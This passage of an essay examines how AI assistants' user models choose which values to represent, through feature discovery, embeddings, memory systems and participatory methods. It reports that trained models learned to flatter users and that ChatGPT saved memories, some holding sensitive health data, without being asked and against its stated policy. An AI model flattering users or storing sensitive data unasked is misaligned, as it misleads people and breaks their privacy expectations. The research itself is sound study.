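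In cases like these, adding a dimension could do harm, and the people it would describe have a strong claim to refuse it. But some members of a group may want a system to recognize them, while others fear surveillance. Making the dimension optional helps only partly, because a system can still infer membership from a blank field. Suppose 5% of users belong to the group, half of them leave the field blank, and 2% of everyone else does too. Then 2.5% of all users are members with a blank field and 1.9% are nonmembers with one, so a user with a blank field has about a 57% chance of belonging to the group.

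A third kind of user wants a hateful value included. Suppose someone asks an assistant to record his contempt for immigrants and prefer answers that share it. The argument from understanding gives him little support, because other people usually understand such contempt and reject it. The argument from authority entitles him to a reason if the assistant refuses. A good reason is that the answers also affect immigrants, who could reasonably object. Even the economist John Harsanyi, who based ethics on satisfying people's preferences, excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice.

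A system can have a category for a user's contempt without acting on it. If it has no such category, it may record him as someone who values security and let the contempt influence its answers to him under that label. A separate dimension with a weight of zero could prevent this, but it would also create a record of his views that someone might misuse. Majorities have also been wrong about what is harmful, as when the DSM classified homosexuality as a disorder. A company that excludes a value should therefore say so and explain why.

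Finally, a gap can arise by accident. Suppose an engineer moving profiles to a new database forgets to copy the column for family duty. Marta gets bad advice, but no group's exclusion caused the error, so on Fricker's account it is bad luck. The company still owes her a fix, as it would for any defect. If it then fixes the errors that large groups report and ignores this one, the gap remains because the company gives some users less weight. The third premise would then be true of why the gap persists, though not of how it began.

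### Could there be a correct set of dimensions?

If there were a single correct list of dimensions, the people who knew it would have a strong claim to choose them. Realists about value believe some things are good whatever anyone thinks of them. John Finnis, in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), lists seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. Realism seems to favor leaving the choice to experts, but it also gives experts a reason to listen to minorities. If family duty is a real good, people who live by it may have noticed something the experts have missed.

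However, a list of what is truly good would not determine what belongs in a user model, because the model has to describe what a person cares about. Even if Finnis is right about his seven goods, an assistant still needs to know that Marta cares about brevity.

Nor can people's choices always determine which dimensions are correct. Write b for an answer's brevity and t for its respect for tradition. Marta's score for any answer is then:

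u = b + 2t = 1.5(b + t) + 0.5(t − b)

A designer could replace brevity and tradition with two new dimensions, the sum b + t and the difference t − b, and give Marta coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5. This model would make the same prediction as the original about every pair of answers, so no number of comparisons could favor one over the other. Marta would understand the original much more easily, which is a good reason to prefer it, but that reason comes from the model's purpose. A model with brevity alone makes worse predictions, so some lists of dimensions are mistaken even if no list is uniquely correct.

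The philosopher John Dupré defends a similar view of biological kinds, which he calls "promiscuous realism", in *The Disorder of Things* (1993). Botanists long placed onions and garlic in the lily family because of how the plants are built, while cooks have good reasons to keep them apart from lilies. Both groupings reflect real similarities, and which is better depends on the purpose. If user models are like this, the choice of dimensions should depend on whose purpose the model serves. A bank may want to predict which customers will take out a loan, while a customer may want help avoiding one. Pluralism can explain why they would need different dimensions, but it doesn't settle whose purpose should come first. The argument from authority is more useful there, because under it the bank must defend its choice to the customer.

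Constructivists think that correct values depend on the standpoint or agreement of the people who hold them. In John Rawls's version, principles of justice are correct if people would agree to them under fair conditions. For an assistant that millions of people share, this suggests choosing the categories through a fair procedure that includes the people being described. In Sharon Street's version, a person's reasons depend on what follows from her own values. That would give Marta authority over her own profile, including the right to add family duty even if nobody else wants that category. But Street accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula, the Roman emperor, could have reason to torture people for fun. On her view, the man who despises immigrants might likewise be right about what belongs in his own profile, so the case for refusing to act on it would have to come from other people's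 reasons.

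## Dimensions set by algorithms or by the model itself

Instead of writing a list of dimensions, developers can have an algorithm look for them in people's choices, fit embeddings whose components have no names, or let a language model describe each user in ordinary sentences. Any of these methods can pick up a value that no researcher thought to list. But people still choose the data, the software and the training goal, and those choices affect which values the system can pick up.

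### From choices to named features

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, start with ordinary preference data and end with a list of features in plain English, each with an estimate of how much people liked it. Their method has three steps:

1. Find how the answers differ. Software from OpenAI turns each answer into a text embedding, a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The researchers subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, with only about four active for a typical pair.
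2. Name the features. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what sets the answers apart, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match its activity.
3. Estimate what people prefer. For each feature, the researchers fit P(a preferred to b) = σ(α + βz + γℓ). Here z is how much more answer a shows the feature than answer b, ℓ is the difference in length, and α is a constant. Including length keeps a feature from getting credit just because it tends to appear in longer answers.

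The algorithm finds the features from the answers alone and uses people's choices only in the final step. Four of the 32 features are active for each pair, so each feature is active in about one pair in eight on average. A difference that appears in one pair in 500 helps little in rebuilding the data, so it is unlikely to become one of the 32 features, even if it determines the choice whenever it appears. Movva and colleagues tried using more features, but these were more redundant and harder to interpret, and they barely improved the predictions.

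The limit on active features also affects which dimensions the algorithm finds. Brevity and respect for tradition predict Marta's choices exactly as well as their sum and difference do, so her choices can't settle which pair to use. A sparse autoencoder can favor the original pair. If two answers differ only in brevity, describing that difference takes one dimension from the original pair but both the sum and the difference from the other, so the original pair fits the limit better. Assuming that few features are active at once tends to produce features that people understand, but it can fail for values that nearly always appear together. If every answer that respects tradition also mentions religion, nothing in the data leads the algorithm to separate the two.

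Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. A conventional preference model predicted annotators' choices better than guessing, and a simple model that used only the discovered features achieved about 67% of that improvement. Some annotators had explained their choices in writing, and a language model judged that 60% of these explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. Some of the features would have been hard to guess in advance. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing AI models, strongly favored headings, lists and bold type, and annotators in another dataset disliked off-the-beaten-path travel tips. Neither preference is among PrefPalette's 19 attributes.

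### What a dataset can measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish between measurable and expressed preferences. A preference is measurable if the answers in a dataset differ in the relevant way, and expressed if that difference predicts which answer people choose. If both answers in every pair are secular, or both are traditional, the dataset can't measure whether anyone cares about tradition.

The datasets PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to hold conversations about their values, but generated the answers differently, which affected how those answers varied. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with a subject such as abortion at all. Community Alignment asked one model to write four answers reflecting "diverse values", and these differ more in content, such as whether they discuss social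 justice or recommend luxury or budget options.

The answers that annotators compared largely determined which values they could express. PRISM's results point to tone and Community Alignment's to content, but this may not reflect a difference in what the two groups care about. To avoid this problem, developers can run the first two steps before they pay anyone to compare answers, see which values are missing, and write answers that include them.

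Expressed preferences also depend on who is choosing. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset. Developers often mix such datasets, so a model may learn a compromise that suits none of these groups.

A discovered feature can also have a misleading name. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowers an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that the answers had brought up sustainability where it wasn't relevant. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators place themselves on the left or in the center. "Raises sustainability when nobody asked" would be a better name. The distinction matters for training because a preference model could learn to mark down sustainability even when a user has asked about it.

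### Can 21 categories cover everyone?

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, used a language model earlier in the process. They started with 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations and kept the 18,319 that were in English and had one question and a clear winner. For each, GPT-4o generated possible reasons the person preferred the winning answer. It then sorted the resulting 4,469 different phrases into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the data. Clarity was the most common, at 48%, followed by thoroughness at 39% and accuracy at 29%.

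More than 89% of the 4,469 phrases fall into these 21 categories. The paper's abstract describes this as capturing more than 89% of "preference variation across individuals", but the analysis treats each choice separately, so it can't show how well the categories describe any one person.

The 1% threshold is a designer's decision within an automatic method, and it removed 209 of the 230 categories. Religious observance would have been removed too if it had explained 165 of the 18,319 choices (0.9%), even if GPT-4o had named it correctly every time.

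GPT-4o also had to guess from the two answers why people preferred one. If Marta chose the longer answer because it took her parents seriously, the model might have written "thoroughness" as her reason.

To check the categories, the researchers asked 50 people to explain other people's choices by selecting from five suggested reasons and "other". They selected "other" 8.35% of the time, from which Vodrahalli and colleagues infer that the 21 categories cover more than 90% of real preferences. That figure is probably too high, because people who don't know a stranger's reason may accept a plausible suggestion. Still, most preference models don't offer an "other" option at all. A stronger test would ask people to explain their own choices before they see any suggestions.

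### Deciding which discovered preferences count

After finding a preference, developers still have to decide whether to act on it. Visitors to Chatbot Arena dislike refusals, which lower an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and many of the answers they choose instead are unsafe. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of these choices before training a preference model. This raised the model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%) without harming its other abilities. The correction seems sensible, but the researchers had to decide that these preferences shouldn't count.

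Movva and colleagues made a similar decision about personalization, recommending that developers personalize low-risk features such as formatting and avoid political or "value-laden" ones, which could lead people into echo chambers. Annotators in Community Alignment differ most in whether they prefer paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most strongly prefer lists, but an estimated 18% prefer paragraphs. Learning this one preference for each annotator, from up to 16 conversations, slightly improved predictions.

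The worry about echo chambers is reasonable, but this policy would probably exclude respect for tradition as value-laden. Marta could then get her answers in paragraphs, but they would give no more attention to her parents. Even if the method discovered exactly what she cares about, the developer could still leave it out.

### Embeddings without names

Developers can skip the naming step altogether. One common method gives each user an embedding made from a shared set of components:

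e = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_K v_K

An algorithm learns each component v from all users' choices and each weight w for an individual user. Developers choose K, the number of components. The method has no word list, but it can describe users only in terms of its components. If every component concerns style, for example, no combination of weights can represent a sense of duty.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on real people. Two years after the original PRISM study, the researchers brought back 530 participants from 52 countries. Each person talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. They discussed a subject of their choice, something important to them, something controversial, and their emotional well-being.

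All four models were versions of Meta's Llama. One had no extra training, and another was trained on the pooled choices of everyone in PRISM. A third had similar training plus an embedding for each participant. The fourth received a written description of the participant, with either demographic facts alone or those facts and a GPT-4o summary of their preferences.

| Model | Share of first choices | Average rating compared with the generic model |
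|---|---|---|
| Personal embedding | 31.8% | +5.78 points |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.33 points |
| Generic model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.61 points |

On a rating scale from 0 to 100, the personal embeddings added only 1.46 points to the improvement from pooled training. About three-quarters of the total improvement therefore came from training that treated everybody alike. When participants ranked the models at the end of their conversations, the difference between personal and pooled training was too small to distinguish from chance.

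The gain may have been small because the original study collected too little data to learn each person's tastes, only about five conversations and 46 ratings per person. Changing tastes are a less likely explanation, since 92% of participants agreed that their 2023 statements still reflected what they wanted from AI. People may also differ less than advocates of personalization expect, as the results of Eldagla and colleagues also suggest. Or the shared components may have captured common differences but missed rare ones, which would barely affect the averages.

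The written descriptions did badly partly because those models gave shorter answers, and people tended to choose longer ones. Each additional 100 characters in a first answer was associated with 57% higher odds of people choosing it. The models were also small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the experiment doesn't show that written descriptions are a poor method for current assistants.

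The trained models also flattered people more and behaved more like friends than tools, and participants rewarded both. Few designers would list "agrees with me too readily" as a dimension to satisfy, but models can learn such a preference without anyone approving it because they are trained only to match people's choices. Kirk and colleagues found the flattery by having a language model score the conversations for four traits they had selected, so they could have missed any other trait the models learned.

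Participants also rated the acceptability of six ways of personalizing an assistant. Methods in which people state their preferences or rate answers averaged 74.2 out of 100. Methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics, chat history or psychological characteristics averaged 52.5. People thought chat history was useful but felt it gave them less autonomy. Personal embeddings resemble the higher-scoring methods because they come from ratings that people chose to give. But people who agree to rate answers have no say over which dimensions an algorithm extracts from the ratings, and they can't read the result.

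The study also casts doubt on tests that use simulated people, such as PAFO's. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o a participant's profile and conversations and asked it to rank the four models. GPT-4o identified the person's favorite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings matched their top-ranked model 68.8% of the time.

### Describing people in sentences

A written description of a person can include any value that words can express. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tested how much information such descriptions preserve. One language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a value profile, a short account of the values that might explain them. A second model then predicted the person's other ratings from the profile.

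The researchers measured how much each kind of information about a person helps prediction:

usable information = (loss without the information) − (loss with it)

Loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to the rating the person chose. Suppose the average loss is 0.60 when the model has no information about a person, 0.50 when it is given that person's earlier ratings, and 0.53 when it is given only the profile. The ratings then provide 0.10 units of usable information and the profile provides 0.07, so the profile preserves 70% of the usable information in the ratings.

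The best profiles preserved more than 70% in each of four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxic language and moral judgments. Demographic facts usually helped very little, except in the survey of political opinions, where party affiliation was a strong clue and demographics did better than profiles. A system would generally learn more about Marta from a few sentences about what she values than from her age, sex and country.

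Sorensen and colleagues also looked for a small set of profiles that could replace individual ones. For toxic language, two profiles preserved 60% of the information in people's ratings, and eight worked about as well as giving each person a separate profile. The approach worked much less well for moral judgments. This suggests that a fixed vocabulary with a handful of types can be enough for one task and far too small for another.

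The profiles still lose some of the information in the ratings, and the average doesn't show what is missing. It could be random noise or a value that the writing model didn't identify. The researchers wrote the instructions for both models and asked for values relevant to the task. Someone who rates comments by a standard that the writing model doesn't classify as a value may get a fluent profile that leaves it out.

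### What ChatGPT chose to remember

Assistants write descriptions like these during ordinary use. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied memories that ChatGPT had saved about real users. Eighty users requested copies of their data, as European data protection law allows, and donated their conversations. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories about 65 of them.

ChatGPT created 96% of these memories without being asked. Dash and colleagues counted a memory as requested only if the user's message contained a phrase such as "remember" or "note that", which appeared in 84 cases. They may have missed requests that were worded differently. Even if they missed half of all requests, ChatGPT would still have created more than 90% of the memories unprompted.

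About 28% of the memories contained personal data as the law defines it, such as names. By a separate measure, 52% contained psychological information, mostly about what people wanted. One memory recorded a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless a user asked, yet 7% of the memories contained data in legally protected categories, most often health. GPT-4o labeled the memories and agreed with human annotators on personal data only 74% of the time, so the 28% and 7% are rough estimates.

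Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the memories are grounded in what users said. This figure comes from a generous test that counts how many of a memory's words appear anywhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. It falls to 47% when the comparison uses only the message that triggered the memory. In a more informative test, GPT-4o judged whether the history supported each memory. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which GPT-4o considered weakly supported.

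These tests can detect a false memory but not a missing one. Suppose ChatGPT notes that Marta is considering a better-paid job four hours away and saves nothing about her parents. The memory would pass every test of accuracy but omit her sense of duty to them. Even in the conversations that produced memories, ChatGPT saved something for only about 9% of users' messages. Nobody asked the users which of the other messages were worth saving, though most probably weren't.

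### When one request becomes a trait

A model's notes about a person can also go beyond the evidence. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a language model extract attributes from the conversations of 47 real users and 30 simulated ones. Three annotators then judged whether the conversations supported each attribute. They found problems considerably more often with attributes from real users than with those from simulated users, which suggests that tests with simulated users make the task look easier than it is.

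The researchers used GPT-5.4 to classify why 1,225 user attributes were uncertain. In 53.9% of cases, the model that inferred the attribute had overgeneralized from narrow evidence, such as inferring from one translation request that a user was learning French. In another 16.1%, it had treated the content of a task as a fact about the user, such as inferring five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter.

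A system that describes users in free text can still distort them by overgeneralizing. If Marta asks for help with a polite letter to her grandmother, the system might record that she prefers formal language and apply this to everything she writes. The study's definition of an attribute encourages such mistakes, because an attribute must be a "stable, long-term, and context-independent" statement about the user. A system that follows this definition has to either drop a preference that holds only during Ramadan or record it as if it held all year.

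The annotators did not know the users, so they could judge whether there was enough evidence for an attribute but not whether the attribute was true. For example, the person who wanted a translation may really have been learning French. The annotators' agreement was also only fair (kappa = 0.31).

Zhang and colleagues also tested how systems use their saved notes. Language models considered 20% to 40% more attributes relevant to a new question than people did. People judged the personalized answer no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases.

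To reduce unsupported attributes, the researchers trained a small model on the annotators' judgments to flag them, then sent the flagged ones back for revision. In a trial with 250 attributes, this raised the share that people accepted from 58% to more than 90%. The method makes the notes more accurate but doesn't add missing information.

### Assistant memory in late 2026

ChatGPT's memory has changed since Dash and colleagues studied it. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the original 2024 system kept a list of separate memories, which tended to go out of date. In June 2026 the company began moving users to a new system. A background process now combines information from many conversations and revises it, so "You're going to Singapore in July" can later become "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

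Users can read and correct a summary of these memories, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the summary may omit details and that the sources listed below an answer may not include everything that shaped it. Selecting "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but doesn't delete the original information. Users can go back to the older list where that option is available. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user complained about losing a list that had served as a set of explicit settings.

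OpenAI judges its memory system by whether it carries useful facts forward, follows users' preferences and stays up to date. These are sensible goals, but a system could do well on all three and still miss what a user cares about most.

Claude's memory consists of short texts on separate topics, which users can read, edit or delete. It is meant to cover everyday context such as a person's work, projects, relationships and communication style. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that by default the memory excludes sensitive subjects, including health, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics and gender identity. Users can turn these on. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy, which would be useful to remember when suggesting recipes.

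For Daniel, who doesn't travel on the Sabbath, the default probably means explaining his rule again whenever he books a flight. The privacy may justify that repetition, especially since other users may not want a record of their religion. The omission is also less hidden than most, because a notice appears the first time Claude declines to save something because it is sensitive. Once a user turns the setting on, a notice appears each time Claude saves such information. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reports that the technology writer David Gewirtz thought repeated warnings might not reassure someone who wants help with a personal struggle.

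Claude's memory is free text, but Anthropic decides which subjects it may contain. Some information, such as criminal history and immigration status, stays out even if a user asks to include it. Leaks of such data could be very harmful. But immigration status can affect which jobs a person may take and whether they can travel, so the people with the most to lose from a leak may also get less useful advice.

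Google's Gemini can also draw on a person's email and photos. These often contain far more than a model can read at once, so the system selects and condenses what seems relevant, which Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* calls "context packing". Google also lets the system determine whether past chats or connected apps would help with a question. Google tells users to remove something Gemini has remembered by deleting all the chats that contain it. That works for a fact the person has stated, but it's harder to find and delete every chat that contributed to a mistaken impression.

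### Better coverage and less visible choices

These methods can represent values that a fixed vocabulary misses. A note can record Daniel's rule about the Sabbath with its exceptions. It can also record that Marta's parents expect her to stay nearby, without filing this under another value. Feature discovery can find an uncommon preference, such as the preference for paragraphs, even if no one suspected it existed.

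The choice of dimensions has moved to places where users are less likely to see it:

| Method | Decisions that replace the list | What people can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered features | Which answers to compare, how many features to keep, which model names them | The names, if the developer publishes them |
| Embeddings | How many components to use, whose choices to learn from | Numbers without names |
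| Written notes | What to tell the writing model, which subjects to exclude | Usually a user's own notes, or a summary |

Everyone who reads a published list of dimensions, such as PrefPalette's, can see the same gaps. A user who reads a summary of what a system remembers about her may notice that it leaves out her parents. But without seeing other users' summaries or the model's instructions, she can't tell whether the system missed one remark or tends to overlook family duty in general.

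The company could find out much more easily by asking a few thousand volunteers to write down five things an adviser ought to know about them, then checking how many appear in the assistant's memory. If the system had recorded 70% of what most people listed but only 30% of what religious people listed, it would be leaving out something religious users care about. The company could then use the missing items to work out whether the cause was a deliberate exclusion, the model's instructions or the model's own judgment. Since the volunteers would use their own words, nobody would need to guess the missing dimensions in advance.

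## Letting the people described choose the dimensions

Asking volunteers what an assistant ought to know about them can expose a missing dimension, but the company still decides whether to add it. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department, ranked forms of participation by how much power they give citizens. Her ladder has eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top, and consultation is the fourth from the bottom. Arnstein counted consultation on its own as tokenism, because officials can listen and then do what they had already planned.

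For user models, three levels matter most:

- Consultation: designers ask people for their views and decide what to do with them.
- Joint design: users and designers draw up the dimensions together, and neither can settle the list alone.
- Control: the people described decide, and designers build what they decided.

*Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) argues for joint design in recommendation systems. It points out that designers usually bring users in to evaluate ideas the designers already have, so the design team's values come first.

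How much say participants have depends on whether they set the dimensions or only fill in values on dimensions already set. A thousand people who rate answers for politeness can change the scores, but they can't replace politeness with something they care about more. Either kind of project can be called participatory. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), a map of participatory AI projects, includes a project if it documents some way for affected people to influence decisions, whether about how to define the problem or only about deployment or oversight.

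### Participants who write the principles

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, that comes close to passing the test. Constitutional AI is a training method in which a model compares two answers using a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." Each principle therefore works much like a dimension. Anthropic had assembled its own list of principles, called a constitution, and the experiment let 1,002 American adults produce another:

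1. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes.
2. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275.
3. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they voted. Each statement's "group-aware consensus" was the estimated share of the first group who agreed with it, multiplied by the share of the second.
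4. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cutoff at 0.723.
5. They merged similar statements, reworded them as 75 principles, and trained a model on the result.

A statement that was equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each, since 0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.723.

Only about half the ideas in the public's list overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and added a principle about being accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's list did about as well at math and language as one trained on Anthropic's, and it showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. The public's model also declined to tell a scary story, probably because one of the new principles was to prefer the "least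 scary" response.

At least one of the public's dimensions reached a product. Anthropic's model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, says the company added a principle on disability rights from this research. Participants wrote the principle, but Anthropic chose which of their principles to adopt.

The public's list also has no principles about avoiding offense to people from non-Western or less industrialized cultures, whereas Anthropic's constitution had four. The starting statements did include "The AI should be respectful of non-Western perspectives." Only American adults voted, so most of the people those four principles protected had no vote. A more democratic procedure can drop a dimension that matters mainly to people it excludes.

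The list also left out statements that divided the two groups, including one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. As a result, readers of the list can't tell that many people cared about the question. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is a little unfair, since the cutoff required much more than a majority, but people too few to form their own opinion group had no special protection.

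### Participants whose values a chatbot writes down

People can agree with a short statement but interpret it differently. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, criticize principles like "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" for giving a model very little guidance. They tried a more detailed method, moral graph elicitation, with 500 Americans.

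Each participant picked one of three difficult questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked what the participant would pay attention to when answering the question, and wrote this up as a "values card" that the participant could edit. GPT-4 then wrote short stories in which someone moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether that person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

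To find the leading values, they used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. It passes support along the arrows from one value to the next. Suppose participants judge that finding the girl a mentor is wiser than listing both sides of the debate, and that helping her make an informed choice is wiser than finding her a mentor. Mentoring and informed choice each receive one arrow, so counting arrows would rank them equally. With PageRank's usual settings, informed choice gets 47% of the total score, mentoring 34% and listing both sides 18%.

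Letting people choose the dimensions used to describe them can help a small group whose experience others recognize as valuable. The researchers found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion, and the most common value in them was "Informed Autonomy". As more people's judgments came in, this value rose toward the top of the PageRank list but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. The result is encouraging, though it covers only one value in one scenario.

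Moral graphs do better on the test than Polis statements, because participants start from their own experience and don't have to fit it into a sentence that strangers will vote on. But every card has to be a list of things to pay attention to when choosing. If someone offers a rule, the chatbot may ask what good the rule is meant to protect. Daniel, who doesn't travel on the Sabbath, might come away with a card about rest and reflection that doesn't mention travel, and an assistant following it could book him a Saturday flight.

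GPT-4 also wrote each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could test this by writing the reverse story for the same pair of values and asking participants whether they agree with that too.

Participants liked the process, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. A minority's card can stay in the graph even if few people rank it highly, which is better than removing it. But the plan is to train models on the leading values in each context, so a card in the graph can still have no effect. The researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph, so nobody could say whether users would notice a difference.

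### Participants who judge prepared answers

OpenAI's project started with answers rather than principles. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that the company had selected. They ranked four prepared answers to each prompt, explained their choices, and scored rubrics, which are written criteria for judging an answer. They also wrote their own rubrics, which gave them a chance to name new dimensions.

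OpenAI compared the participants' rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Rankings from a model applying the Spec matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Where the rankings differed, researchers and a reasoning model drafted changes to the Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred some and set others aside. Nobody checked the final proposals with the participants. Like the patients who commented on drafts of the DSM, they had no say in how reviewers used their input.

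The project also focused on preferences "shared across the crowd". This makes sense for a company setting defaults for everyone, but it filters out a criterion that matters only to observant users, however clearly they write it down.

A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), turned criteria from a crowd into explicit rubrics for contested prompts. Scores based on these rubrics predicted human rankings that the researchers had not used to build the rubrics, so people's stated criteria evidently carry information about their choices. Outsiders can also read a rubric to see why a crowd preferred an answer.

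Participants in the Community Alignment dataset had less control over the dimensions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that the researchers started with four value dimensions from earlier work, including traditional versus secular values and individualism versus collectivism. About 200 people in each of five countries then judged answers that varied along these dimensions. They could describe a different answer if none suited them, and they wrote their own answers to four more prompts. The researchers classified what people wrote under the four dimensions or as some other value, then prioritized two of the four in a survey of 15,000 people.

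Participants could therefore have revealed a missing dimension, but only if the researchers recognized it as one, and they accept that they may have missed relevant values.

Still, the project helped people with traditional values considerably. When models generated four answers in the ordinary way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. Asking a single model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%, even though the instruction didn't mention tradition.

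Some projects change whose judgments count but keep the criteria the same. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) borrows from sortition, the practice of choosing citizens by lot. It trained models on preferences from panels designed to resemble the American adult population. The best of these models outranked one trained on everyone in the PRISM dataset when GPT-5.2 judged their answers against the 75 public principles. Panel members could affect how well a model followed those principles but could not add new ones.

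Two smaller trials from 2026 let people start with their own criteria. At the event described in *Practitioner Voices Summit* (2026), teachers built personal rubrics for judging AI tools, and the organizers told them not to shy away from their values. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) reports what blind participants wanted from pictures of braille notetakers, portable devices that come with either a braille or a standard keyboard. A rubric based only on accuracy would have accepted pictures of either, but the participants consistently preferred the braille keyboard, partly because it fits their campaign for public investment in accessible technology.

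### Communities that keep their own categories

In all these projects, an outside organization started the process and could end it. The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, instead start from the position that Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves, including how the data represent them. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The earlier FAIR principles encouraged scientists to make data easy to find and reuse but did not address who should decide how to use them. CARE is not law, so it binds only institutions that adopt it.

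The classification of Māori iwi, often translated as tribes, shows how such authority works alongside a state. Belonging to an iwi depends on descent, which Māori communities have their own ways of tracing and recognizing. But Stats NZ, New Zealand's statistics agency, keeps the official list and runs the census. The 2018 census collected too little usable information on iwi for official statistics, and Stats NZ then worked with Te Kāhui Raraunga, a Māori data trust, to produce estimates. Controlling a category helps a community much less if someone else collects the data badly.

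Some communities avoid that dependence by building the technology themselves. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) cites Te Hiku Media, which develops speech recognition for and by Māori people, and Masakhane, a network that builds language technology for and by Africans. Owning the system gives a community the strongest control over its categories, but it takes money and expertise that few groups have.

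Letting the people described choose the dimensions also requires an organization to represent them. Māori have institutions that can negotiate with a statistics agency. People who feel a strong duty to their parents usually don't think of themselves as a group, so Marta has no one to negotiate for her.

### How a minority's dimension can survive a vote

Suppose 100 users vote on what an assistant should record, and each can support as many dimensions as they like. Ten of them are religiously observant. The last column multiplies the shares of support in the two groups, as in the Polis experiment:

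| Proposed dimension | Observant users in favor (of 10) | Others in favor (of 90) | Total | Group-aware score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 8 | 81 | 89 | 0.72 |
| Formality | 7 | 72 | 79 | 0.56 |
| Humor | 4 | 63 | 67 | 0.28 |
| Religious observance | 10 | 18 | 28 | 0.20 |

Under simple majority rule, the first three dimensions pass and observance fails, even though every observant user wanted it. Most of the other users had no use for it, though they probably had nothing against it.

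With a cutoff of 0.5, the group-aware score drops humor because observant users aren't interested in it, but it also drops observance because the other users aren't interested in that. Multiplying support across groups gives each group something like a veto. This is valuable when a majority might impose a principle on people who reject it, but it doesn't help a minority add a dimension. The calculation also assumes that the software has identified observant users as a group. In the Polis experiment, the software found only two groups among more than a thousand Americans.

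A better rule for this purpose would keep every dimension that a majority supports and add any that has, say, 80% support within one group. Observance would then be included. But somebody has to decide which groups count, and a group united by contempt for immigrants could use the same rule to add a dimension. The designers would need a separate limit on dimensions that harm other people.

Another option is to reserve seats for the group, as New Zealand has done for Māori in its Parliament since 1867. But one observant member on a panel of ten will lose nine to one if the panel decides by majority and the others aren't interested. Reserving places on the list of dimensions would be more effective, and the group could fill them as it liked.

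Proportional voting can give each group of users a share of the list without anyone defining the groups in advance, because people form a group by voting alike. If the list has ten places and a tenth of the voters rank the same dimension first, that dimension gets a place. The number of places determines how large a group must be. On a list of 19, like PrefPalette's, a dimension would need about 5.3% of voters, so a group that made up 5% of users would fall just short.

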